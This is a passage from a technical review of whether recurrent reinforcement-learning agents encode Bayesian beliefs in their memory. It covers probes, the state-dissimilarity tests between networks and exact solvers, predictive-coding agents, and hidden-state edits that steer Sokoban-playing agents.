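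The threshold therefore describes what successful Q-learning agents had in their memories, not the minimum needed for success. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest extending their study to methods that adjust the policy directly and expect similar results, but agents that learn no value estimate have less need to track their position.

### Networks that only predict value

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, simulated two conditioning tasks that other researchers had used with mice. The simulated agent takes no actions. In each trial, a drop of liquid follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, except that in the second task it fails to arrive in 10% of trials. The simulation runs in steps of 0.2 seconds. The exact belief is a probability distribution over 25 states, each of which specifies whether the animal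 is waiting for a reward or for the next odour, and how long it has been waiting.

The second task shows why the true state would be an unfair target. Whether a reward will come is settled when the odour appears, but no observer can know it yet. The probability of an omission starts at 10% and rises while no reward comes. It is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5)$, or 18%, by the time half of the rewards would have arrived, 53% by the time nine tenths would have, and 100% after 2.8 seconds.

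For each task, they trained 12 GRU networks with 50 units to predict discounted future reward. At each step, the network's error was $r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{V}_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward, $\hat{V}$ is the network's prediction and $\gamma$ is 0.93. After training, these errors were nearly identical to those of a model that computed the exact belief and predicted value from it. Like the mice's dopamine responses to the reward, the networks' errors at the time of reward shrank with longer waits in the first task and grew with longer waits in the second.

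Hennig and colleagues then fitted a linear readout from the hidden state to the 25 entries of the belief and tested it on new trials. It explained 61% of the variance in the first task and 67% in the second. For the same networks before training, the figures were 38% and 41%. Training made the hidden state more belief-like, but networks with random weights already reached about three fifths of the final score.

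The belief-like content also wasn't necessary for the prediction. Hennig and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the second task and found that two units were enough to match the belief model's errors. These small networks encoded the belief much less well than the larger ones. The training target is a single number, so training does not require a network to keep all 25 probabilities.

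Larger untrained networks also scored better, as the reservoir effect would suggest. With well-chosen random weights and only the final readout trained, a network could predict value nearly as well as a fully trained one, and a linear readout could recover the belief from it. The two kinds of network differed more clearly in how their hidden states moved over time. In the second task, the exact belief returns to its resting point (the state of waiting for the next odour) about 15 steps after an odour, and sooner after a reward. Every trained network with 50 units also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, whereas random networks tuned to predict value well took around 200 steps in both cases.

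Even this measure does not rule out a simpler explanation. In both tasks, the exact belief is a fixed function of the last event and the time since it happened. A network with a clock that restarts at every odour and reward would therefore have enough information to reconstruct the belief without computing a probability. In another task, the size of the reward changed between blocks of five trials. Hennig and colleagues again found belief-like activity, but the latest reward was enough to identify the current block. None of these tasks requires a network to combine several noisy signals, as the Tiger problem does.

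### Beliefs about which task it is

The same hypothesis appears in work on meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one by updating its hidden state, without changing its weights. Alver and Precup (2021) propose in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* that the hidden state acts as a belief about which task the agent is facing.

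Alver and Precup tested this without looking at the hidden state. They compared a standard agent, which keeps its memory from one episode to the next, with one whose memory they erased after each episode. From the second episode on, they also told this agent which task it was in. They reasoned that if both agents behaved alike, the standard agent's memory must be supplying the identity of the task.

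In one environment, one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. In the other environment, the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor, and the agent gets two attempts to reach it. The two agents learned at a similar rate and reached similar results. In the first environment, both earned an average of 9.5 from ten pulls, which is the best possible average for an agent that has to guess once.

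Alver and Precup conclude that the hidden state is acting as a belief, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. A single pull reveals which arm pays, so the belief jumps from 0.5 to certainty, with no intermediate confidence for the memory to represent. The agents also may not need the hidden state to behave as they do, since their inputs include the last action and reward. If these inputs carry over between episodes, an agent can repeat an action that paid and switch after one that did not. In the corridor, it can keep walking in the direction of its last move and turn round at an end that has no goal.

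They also cite a result from *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019), where giving such an agent the output of a separate belief network did not change its final behavior. They explain this by the agent already estimating the state internally, but the result would be the same if the agent didn't need the belief.

### Belief geometry in sequence predictors

Training a network to predict the next symbol in a sequence favours representing beliefs more strongly than training on reward does. It penalises the network for ignoring anything in the past that affects what comes next, whether or not it matters for reward. These networks take no actions, so results from them may not carry over to agents.

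If a source of symbols has three hidden states, every belief about it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point. For some sources, the points that can occur form a fractal, and researchers look for a linear map that turns the network's internal vectors into the same pattern. They call this arrangement of points belief geometry.

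Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) report that both recurrent networks and transformers represent beliefs in this way, as if updating them by Bayes' rule after each symbol. Some of these beliefs concern "quantum" and "post-quantum" models of the data, in which the hidden state is not an ordinary probability distribution over a list of possibilities. This complicates the comparison with an exact belief, because several models can generate the same sequences and each has its own belief. A network that matches one belief poorly may be tracking another.

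Transformers process earlier symbols in parallel through a mechanism called attention, instead of updating a hidden state step by step. Simplex (2025), a research group that studies belief geometry, found that attention can produce the same geometry by splitting the recurrent update into separate components and computing them in parallel. The geometry of the beliefs therefore does not determine how a network computes them.

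### Agreement without Bayes' rule

*Echo of Bayes* starts from the hypothesis that learned memories implement approximate Bayesian inference. According to its abstract, probes of trained recurrent networks in two environments reconstructed belief distributions that closely match the true ones. This agreement shows that, at least for histories like those tested, the hidden state keeps the information the belief depends on in a form the probe can read. If probes of an untrained network do much worse on the same histories, training must have contributed.

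High agreement does not show that the network applies Bayes' rule. A Tiger agent that stored the complete list of sounds would pass the test perfectly, because the log-odds are a weighted sum of the sounds and even a linear probe could calculate them from the list. The inference would then take place in the probe. A second test, predicting the network's hidden state from the belief, would expose this because the belief does not determine the order of the sounds.

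A network can also follow a different update rule that gives nearly the same results. Suppose that the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 before each new sound. Bayes' rule then requires a nonlinear update, even on the log-odds scale. A much simpler rule is a leaky count: multiply the old total by 0.7, then add 1.73 for a "left" or subtract 1.73 for a "right". Reading the total as log-odds gives these probabilities that the tiger is on the left:

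| Sounds heard | Exact belief | Leaky count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| left, left | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| left, right | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| left, right, left | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| left, left, right | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| five lefts, then right | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Across the eight possible sequences of three sounds, weighted equally, the leaky count explains 99% of the variance in the exact belief. The linear readouts of Hennig and colleagues explained far less in their tasks.

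Trained networks may well work in a similar way. *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports that purely linear recurrent networks with a softmax readout, which turns their outputs into probabilities, predict sequences almost as well as the exact Bayesian filter. Some of these networks were built by hand and others learned from data. Outside the special cases that Zhao and colleagues identified, a network with a linear update cannot be following Bayes' rule.

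The last row of the table shows where the two rules differ. The exact belief hardly changes after the third "left", because the tiger might have moved in the meantime, so a single "right" brings it close to 0.5. The leaky count keeps rising, and it takes more contrary evidence to bring it back down. An experimenter who compared the two only on sequences of up to three sounds would probably miss the difference.

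## Testing whether the agent and the exact solver compute alike

A Tiger agent that stores every sound would pass a test that decodes the belief from its memory, but it would fail one that predicts its memory from the belief. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) test both directions, using a method they adapted from theoretical computer science, where it is used to compare the computations of two machines.

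### Mapping one machine onto another

A recurrent network with fixed weights is a state machine, because its current state and the next input determine its output and next state. An exact solver, a program that applies Bayes' rule and then acts or predicts optimally, is also a state machine, and its state is a sufficient statistic of the history.

Let machine $N$ have the update rule $u_N$ and the output rule $f_N$, and let $M$ have $u_M$ and $f_M$. $M$ simulates $N$ if a single function $\phi$ translates the states of $N$ into states of $M$ so that, for every state $s$ that $N$ can reach and every input $x$,

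$$\phi\big(u_N(s,x)\big) = u_M\big(\phi(s),x\big), \qquad f_N(s,x) = f_M\big(\phi(s),x\big)$$

The first equation means that translating and then updating gives the same state as updating and then translating. The second means that the outputs agree. If each machine simulates the other, Mikulik and colleagues consider them computationally equivalent.

A trained network never satisfies these equations exactly, so they measured how far it falls short:

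1. Feed the same inputs to both machines and record their states.
2. Train a small neural network, $\phi$, to predict one machine's state from the other's.
3. On new input sequences, calculate the mean squared error of the predicted states. This is the state dissimilarity, $D_s$.
4. Put each predicted state into the target machine and compare the resulting output with the original machine's output. The difference is the output dissimilarity, $D_o$.

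They then repeated the procedure with the two machines swapped. From network to solver, $D_s$ is the error of a nonlinear probe for the belief, much like the readouts of Hennig and colleagues. This test adds the reverse direction, from solver to network.

Even a perfect result in both directions would not mean that the agent and the solver do the same arithmetic, because a network that stores log-odds would still count as equivalent to a solver that stores probabilities.

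### The same coin flips in a different order

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the exact probability that the next flip is heads is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, so the solver only has to store the two counts. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both put it in the state "two heads, one tail", where it predicts heads with probability 0.6.

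A network might end up in different states after these sequences, such as (0.6, 1) and (0.6, −1), where the first number is its prediction and the second records something about the order. Mapping the network onto the solver is easy because $\phi$ can send both vectors to "two heads, one tail" without error.

In the other direction, $\phi$ receives the same solver state for both sequences, so it can return only one vector. The midpoint, (0.6, 0), gives the smallest average squared error, but its second number is off by 1 for each sequence. More training or a more flexible $\phi$ cannot remove this error, so $D_s$ stays above zero.

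$D_o$ may not reveal the problem, because the midpoint still produces the right prediction if the network's output depends only on the first number. If the output depends on both numbers, the midpoint could produce a wrong prediction, since the network never reaches that state by itself. The amount of order information a network could store grows quickly with the number of flips. Twenty flips can produce 1,048,576 different sequences but only 21 counts of heads.

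### Why training on many tasks favours exact predictions

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, had given a theoretical reason to expect a match between trained networks and exact solvers. In the coin task, each training episode uses a new coin, and the loss at each flip is $-\ln$ of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. Among all episodes that begin heads-tails-heads, 60% continue with heads. If the network predicts heads with probability $q$ after this beginning, its average loss is

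$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

The minimum is at $q = 0.6$, where the loss is 0.673. Predicting the observed frequency of heads, two thirds, gives 0.683. The same reasoning applies to every other history, so a network that minimises the loss makes exactly the same predictions as the Bayesian solver. Averaging over many coins is enough to produce this match, even though the network is never given the bias of a coin or a correct posterior during training.

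This argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal predictor and that training finds it. It also concerns only the network's outputs. Ortega and colleagues go further and describe the trained memory as a state machine that tracks sufficient statistics, but the loss does not penalise a network for representing heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, as long as it makes the same predictions after both.

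### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues tested both claims on 14 tasks, training ten LSTM networks for each. In ten of the tasks, the network had to predict the next observation, which was a coin flip, one of three symbols, or a number from a Gaussian or exponential distribution with an unknown parameter. The other four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms with unknown average rewards. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

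The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the solvers. Mikulik and colleagues compared predicted probabilities directly for the prediction tasks, but compared rewards for the bandits because several policies can be optimal. Networks from different training runs behaved differently at first and then converged on the optimal behaviour. In example episodes, they still matched it over 30 steps, ten more than in training. Networks with no recurrence and only a short window of recent steps did much worse.

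The LSTM's state had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks, but the solver's had only two to four. To compare the two, the researchers reduced the LSTM states to their principal components, the directions in which the states varied most, and kept as many components as the solver had numbers. These components captured 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks' states.

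Mapping from network to solver gave low $D_s$ and $D_o$ for nearly all tasks. Mapping from solver to network often gave a $D_o$ too large to ignore. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks learned non-minimal sufficient statistics, as in the coin example, and note that nothing in the training pushed them to merge equivalent histories.

That is plausible, but their procedure could also have produced some of the mismatch. To put a solver state into the LSTM, they set the first few components to the values predicted by $\phi$ and the others to their averages. Suppose a network's memory depends only on the counts of heads and tails, but one of the smaller components affects its output. Replacing that component with its average would change the output even though the memory contained nothing redundant. A more direct test would be to give the network the same flips in different orders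 and compare the resulting states.

Untrained networks often had a $D_s$ as low as that of trained ones, probably because of the reservoir effect. A low $D_s$ from network to solver is therefore weak evidence that training produced a belief. Adding $D_o$ in this direction does not help much. An untrained network will usually have a high $D_o$, but only because its outputs are poor, which comparing behaviour would already show.

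*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. It compared the hidden states of recurrent networks with sufficient statistics for walks on a grid. Predicting the hidden state from the statistic was a more discriminating test than the reverse. The hidden states contained the statistic but also varied in ways it did not explain.

If order is irrelevant to a task, the designer can also prevent the network from storing it. In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) trained networks for statistical inference with an architecture that pools observations without regard to order, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads always give the same result. This architecture would not work for a tiger that moves between sounds, because the most recent sound then matters more than earlier ones.

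All 14 of Mikulik and colleagues' tasks had hidden parameters that stayed fixed within an episode. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* studied data whose statistics change, and found that trained networks could match the predictions of two general Bayesian methods. That result concerns performance, though, so the networks' memories may have been quite different from those of the Bayesian methods.

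### Training the memory to predict

If reward gives an agent no reason to form a compact memory, another training objective might. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared two agents with layers of the same size. Both had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow bottleneck layer, which supplied all the information for choosing actions. Every part of the standard agent learned from reward. In the other agent, the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learned only from predicting the next observation and reward, and only the policy that read the bottleneck learned from reward.

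The predictive agent's bottleneck describes a probability distribution $q_t$ over a latent vector $m_t$. Its training maximises

$$\ln p(o_{t+1}|m_t,a_t) + \ln p(r_{t+1}|m_t,a_t) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1})$$

averaged over samples of $m_t$ and over episodes. The first two terms reward good predictions. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as they differ, to penalise changes in the bottleneck from one step to the next. Recording the order of coin flips would require extra changes that do not improve the predictions, so this term discourages it. Kuo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01.

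They used six classes of task with computable solutions:

- a bandit with fixed reward probabilities;
- bandits whose reward probabilities change over time;
- the Tiger problem with a listening accuracy of 0.8 or 0.7;
- a version in which the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step;
- an "oracle bandit", in which one arm reveals which of the others is best;
- a cart that has to find a hidden goal at one end of a track.

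Both agents came close to the optimal return on every task except the oracle bandit and the harder version of the moving Tiger, where only the predictive agent did. The table shows $D_s$, in hundredths, when $\phi$ predicts an agent's layer from the exact belief. Lower values mean the belief leaves less of the layer unexplained.

| Task | Bottleneck, reward only | Bottleneck, predictive | Recurrent layer, reward only | Recurrent layer, predictive |
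| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit, fixed | 5.4 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Bandit, changing (symmetric arms) | 2.4 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| Moving Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 29.5 | 14.4 |
| Moving Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 20.7 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | 53.7 | 39.3 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 32.8 |

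In every row of the table, the predictive agent's bottleneck was closer to the belief, even in tasks where both agents earned nearly the same return. A probe for the belief would have missed this in the Tiger problem. With an accuracy of 0.8, the error in predicting the belief from the bottleneck was 0.0008 for the reward-only agent and 0.0031 for the predictive one. Both errors are small, and their ranking is the opposite of the table's.

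The recurrent layers of both agents, which carry information from one step to the next, remained far from the minimal belief. The bottleneck is a summary that the agent recomputes at each step. Through prediction, the agent therefore learned to base its actions on something close to the belief, but its memory still contained much more. The extra content can affect an action only if some of it reaches the bottleneck.

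Mean squared error depends on the scale of the vectors, which may differ between the agents' layers. If Kuo and colleagues did not rescale the vectors first, scale could explain part of the difference in the table. $D_o$ does not have this problem, and it was low for both agents in most tasks. Replacing the reward-only agent's bottleneck with one predicted from the belief hardly changed its return, so whatever else the bottleneck contained had little effect on the agent's performance.

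### An arm that reveals the answer

The two agents also behaved differently on the oracle bandit, which has eleven arms and lasts six steps. One of the first ten arms pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the good arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the good one. Pulling the eleventh arm earns 0.55 on average, which is less than any other arm pays. But an agent that pulls it first and then pulls the good arm for the remaining five steps earns an average total of 25.55, compared with 14.4 for an agent that tries the first ten arms until it finds the good one.

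The predictive agent learned the optimal policy. The reward-only agent learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use what it learned from that pull. The error in predicting the belief from the reward-only agent's bottleneck was 0.0645 on average, about 13 times the error from its recurrent layer. This suggests that the agent's memory often held the good arm's number but did not pass it to the policy. The results varied a lot between training runs, so this may be true of only some of the agents.

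Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a more belief-like bottleneck helps in unfamiliar conditions. They trained both agents on the moving Tiger with a listening accuracy of 0.7 and tested them, without further training, at 0.8. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94 and the reward-only agent's was −25.56. However, the reward-only agent was already worse on the training task, so its lower score may reflect a weaker policy rather than poorer generalisation. The belief update learned in training was also no longer exact in the test, because each sound should shift the log-odds by 1.39 at an accuracy of 0.8 but only by 0.85 at 0.7. An agent that kept using the old value would listen longer than necessary, but the penalty for extra listening is small compared with the penalty for meeting the tiger.

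In a second test of this kind, the agents trained on oracle bandits where the good arm was always among the first five arms, then continued training on bandits where it was among the other five. The predictive agent learned the new version faster.

### What made the difference

The predictive agent differed from the other agent in its predictive objective, its KL penalty, and its memory, which reward did not train. Kuo and colleagues tested the last two differences separately.

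Training the memory on reward as well did not consistently bring it closer to the belief. The bottleneck moved slightly closer in the fixed bandit but further away in the oracle bandit. Excluding reward from the memory's training was therefore not what made it belief-like.

Removing the KL penalty had mixed effects. In the fixed bandit, $D_s$ from belief to bottleneck rose only from 0.008 to 0.010, still far below the reward-only agent's 0.054, and in one of the changing bandits it fell. Kuo and colleagues attribute the better representations largely to prediction, and the results from the two-armed bandits support this. In the oracle bandit, however, $D_o$ from belief to bottleneck rose from 0.033 to 0.593 without the penalty, which is worse than the reward-only agent's 0.120 on this measure.

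A narrow bottleneck cannot explain the results, because both agents had one. In the oracle bandit, the predictive agent also still matched the belief closely when its bottleneck was widened to as many as 32 dimensions, but it did badly with one or two.

In all these tasks, nearly everything that helps predict the next observation also helps earn reward. Prediction may be less useful when observations contain irrelevant detail, because a memory trained to predict them can be forced to keep that detail, as Subramanian and colleagues' example shows.

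### Memories with a part called "belief"

Some designers go further and give the agent an explicit representation of its belief. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) starts from RWKV, a recurrent network that can process whole sequences in parallel during training. The agent bases its actions on two quantities derived from the recurrent state. $\mu_t$ is meant to represent what the agent believes, and $\Sigma_t$ how uncertain it is.

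Xiao tested a simplified version without a full RWKV network. Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and the agent receives noisy readings of it. The noise level is also hidden and varies between episodes. At each step, the agent can wait, which loses it 0.05, or guess the label, which gains it 1 if right and loses it 1 if wrong.

An agent needs to estimate the noise to judge how strongly a reading supports a label. After a single reading of 0.6, the log-odds in favour of +1 are $2 \times 0.6/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The label is almost certainly +1 if $\sigma = 0.3$, but the probability of +1 is only 0.70 if $\sigma = 1.2$.

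| Agent | Return, training noise | Return, stronger noise | Calibration error, training noise | Calibration error, stronger noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.643 | 0.024 | 0.164 |
| Mean and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 | 0.025 | 0.160 |
| Mean and uncertainty, trained on exact beliefs | 0.921 | 0.634 | 0.027 | 0.170 |

With three training runs per agent, these differences in return are too small to show that any design is better. An agent with no memory earned 0.909 and 0.630, so memory does little to improve return on this task. The third agent was trained with an additional loss that moved its memory closer to the exact belief about the label. It had the lowest return of the three and the largest calibration error under stronger noise, which Xiao interprets as overfitting to the training conditions.

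The names "mean" and "uncertainty" describe the designer's intention. In the general version of the design, both quantities are learned functions of the recurrent state. The basic training objective only rewards good actions and accurate value estimates, so it would not stop the network from using $\Sigma_t$ for something else. Even a correct estimate of the noise would not measure uncertainty about the label. After ten readings with an average of 1 and $\sigma = 1.2$, the noise is unchanged, but the log-odds are 13.9 and the label is practically certain.

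### Learning a belief from the true state

Training can also tie the memory to the belief more directly if a simulator provides the true state. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (a different team from the one that froze recurrent networks), used this approach in an agent called Believer. It learns in three stages:

1. An encoder learns to compress the true state, keeping what matters for reward and leaving out what the agent can already see.
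2. A recurrent network reads the history and learns to generate samples of this compressed state. Together, the samples represent the belief.
3. A policy learns to act from the current observation and the samples. It no longer needs the true state.

In the Sphinx task, one of three boxes contains a reward of 1, and the agent can take a penalty of 0.2 to see briefly which one it is. Asking and remembering the answer earns 0.8, and guessing earns 0.33 on average. Agents that learn from reward struggle to discover this, because asking only lowers their reward until they have learned to use the answer. When asking carried no penalty, all the methods that Wang and colleagues compared learned a nearly optimal policy. With a penalty of 0.3, only Believer did. Because Believer learned to predict the state, it benefited from asking even before it had learned to act on the answer.

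Compression mattered here too, since Believer did much worse in Sphinx and one other task without the penalty that kept its encoding of the state compact.

Wang and colleagues plotted samples from the learned belief in Sphinx. The samples formed a cluster for the correct box if the agent had asked, and were spread over the clusters for all three boxes if it had not. So the belief reflected whether the agent knew the correct box. But a plot like this cannot show whether the probabilities are right, because samples split 60/20/20 between the boxes would look much like samples split equally.

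### Calibration

A belief is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, boxes given a probability of 0.7 should contain the reward 70% of the time.

Xiao's calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy when the agent guesses. Under the stronger noise, the gap was about 16 percentage points for both main agents. But the confidence values come from the policy's relative preference for the two guesses, not from $\Sigma_t$, so the error does not show whether the part called "uncertainty" is calibrated.

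Lying Sphinx, another of Believer's test tasks, would allow a direct check. In this task, the answer is random half the time. If the random answers are spread equally over the three boxes, an answer is correct with probability 2/3, so the exact belief after one answer is 2/3 for the named box and 1/6 for each of the others. A second answer that names the same box raises its probability to 8/9, and one that names a different box leaves the two named boxes at 4/9 each. An experimenter could count how many of Believer's samples represent each box and compare the shares with these values. Believer earned high returns in this task, but a memory that only ranked the boxes correctly and tracked when to stop asking could earn them too.

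An agent can be calibrated without computing the exact belief. The Tiger agent that remembers only the latest sound is perfectly calibrated if it always assigns a probability of 0.85 to the side the sound came from. Only a comparison with the solver's belief after the same history would show that it ignored the earlier sounds.

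## Changing the memory and watching the agent

A Tiger agent that waits for a lead of two can open a door only after an even number of sounds. If its hidden state also encodes the total number of sounds, that total will help predict when the agent acts, even if only the lead affects its actions. Recording more episodes won't remove this correlation, because the same history determines both the total and the action.

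An experimenter can test whether the agent uses the total by changing it in memory while keeping the lead fixed, and can test the lead by doing the reverse. If the agent goes back to listening when the lead is changed from two to zero, it uses the lead. Because the experimenter sets the number in both tests, the history can no longer explain why the number matches the action.

### Four ways to change a memory

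The simplest intervention is a reset, which returns the hidden state to its value at the start of every episode. Suppose an agent in Bakker's T-maze has passed the sign and is walking down the corridor. If it relies on its memory of the sign, it should turn correctly only half the time after a reset. As a control, the experimenter can reset the memory just before the agent sees the sign, which should change nothing. A reset erases the whole memory, so it can show that the agent needs its memory but not which part it needs.

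A swap is more specific:

1. Run one episode in which the sign points north and another in which it points south.
2. Pause both at the same place in the corridor.
3. Exchange the two hidden states and let both episodes continue.

If the hidden state carries the direction, the agent should now turn the wrong way almost every time, not just half the time. Swapping states between two episodes with the same sign is the control, and it should leave the turns unchanged. The two episodes should otherwise be as similar as possible, since a swap transfers every difference between them. (The memory transfer between blind navigation agents was a different test, because the second agent had trained to use the copied memories.)

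The other two interventions use a linear probe. Leaving out the constant term, the probe reads a value $w \cdot h$ from the hidden state $h$. The smallest change that makes it read a chosen value $\alpha$ instead is

$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the hidden state is $h = (2, 1)$ and the probe has $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the reading is 2. Positive readings mean "north" and negative ones "south". Setting $\alpha = 0$ changes $h$ to $(0.8, -0.6)$, which removes its component along $w$. The agent should then still walk to the junction but turn correctly only about half the time. Setting $\alpha = -2$ changes $h$ to $(-0.4, -2.2)$, which writes "south" into the memory, and the agent should turn south.

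The control for both edits is a change of the same length in a random direction, here 2 units for the removal and 4 for the new value. A removal needs another check, because the network may store a second copy of the fact in a direction that the probe gave no weight. If the removal doesn't change the agent's behavior, the experimenter can fit a new probe to the edited hidden states. If the new probe still recovers the sign, the removal was incomplete, and the test can't show whether the agent uses the fact.

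### Hidden states the network never visits

An edit can create a memory that no history would produce. In the Tiger problem, a lead of two after three sounds is impossible, so training never shaped what the network does in that state. An experimenter who changes the total number of sounds from two to three, while leaving the lead at two, might see the agent act oddly and wrongly conclude that it uses the total.

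An edit can also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the agent doesn't use a piece of information. If the memory holds two copies of a fact and the edit changes only one, the agent may keep acting on the old value.

Random changes of equal size only partly solve the first problem, because a network may respond little to most random directions and strongly to the few along which its hidden states normally vary, whatever those directions encode. Testing a specific prediction gives better protection, because a malfunctioning agent might turn at random but is unlikely to turn north after every "north" edit and south after every "south" edit.

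Another safeguard is to let the network produce the changed memory itself. A swap pairs an old memory with a new observation, both from real episodes, although the combination may still be unfamiliar to the network. In the POPGym Arcade tests that shuffled early observations, the network also computed the altered memory itself.

### Planning-like behaviour without a built-in planner

The most detailed interventions on recurrent agents come from work on Sokoban, a puzzle game. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. It sees the whole board at every step, so it has no hidden facts to remember. Researchers have instead looked in its memory for a plan, meaning a record of what it will do later.

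*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the agent that all these studies use. Its hidden state consists of grids with the same layout as the board. The main version has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. It has no component for simulating moves or searching through them, and it learns from reward alone. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of test levels, compared with 84% for an agent that simulates future moves with a learned model.

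Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to generalise to new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from more time to think. The DRC trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. To test thinking time, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler LSTM agent showed no such gain.

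Memory matters less on easy levels. To build their sets of levels, Guez and colleagues trained a smaller DRC and reset its hidden state at every step. It still solved around 95% of the easy levels. The medium levels are those this agent failed to solve in ten attempts. Some may require a memory that lasts from one move to the next, but others may only require more computation per move than the smaller network could do.

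The benefit of standing still suggests that something in the hidden state improves while the board stays the same, but the experiment could not show what.

### Writing a new plan into the memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues also used their probes of the agent's future moves to steer it. Each probe has a vector of 32 numbers for each answer it can give about a square, such as "left" or "never". To change how the agent represented a square, they added the vector for the desired answer to the hidden state at that square.

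They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent chose the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had used it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with vectors of similar length from untrained, randomly initialised probes. The table shows success rates in percent.

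| Edited layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes worked far better on average, but the random ones worked surprisingly often. For the agent's path at layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in well over half the levels. Random probes probably worked this often because almost any disturbance on the short path can make the agent avoid it. The strongest evidence therefore comes from box routes at layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

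Further tests fit this explanation. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long way, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. They concluded that the agent chooses its own path more by avoiding squares marked "never". They also varied the strength of the edits, and both weak and strong ones failed. They suspect that strong edits pushed the hidden state outside its normal range, because editing more squares helped when the edits were weak but did harm when they were strong.

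The edits that made the agent better at the game are the most convincing, because a malfunctioning network is unlikely to start solving levels it had failed. In another 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and pushing it onto that target straight away blocked the agent's path to a second box. The agent solved none of these levels without extra thinking time and most of them with it. Writing the right move into its memory let it solve levels without the extra time.

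The effect depended on where Bush and colleagues edited the memory. At layer 2, writing in a step for the agent worked well, but writing in a push for the box did no better than random vectors. Their work leaves open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Edits on hard levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a DRC they had trained themselves. They counted something in the memory as a plan only if a simple model could read the agent's future actions from the hidden state, and changing what the model read also changed those actions accordingly. They used 24,000 cases from a standard set of hard levels instead of hand-made levels. They calculated each edit with a version of the formula above, so the size of the change depended on the existing reading, and they set the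 readings for competing directions to zero.

| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes predicted the next box about as well as the agent's own direction did, but editing either had little effect. So a good probe score did not guarantee that an edit would work.

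The average for box directions is low partly because the agent would not make bad moves, such as pushing a box against a wall when it later needed to get the box away from that wall. For the best-case figure, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end of this kind. This is a fairer test of an agent that avoids mistakes, but three attempts also give an edit more chances to succeed by luck.

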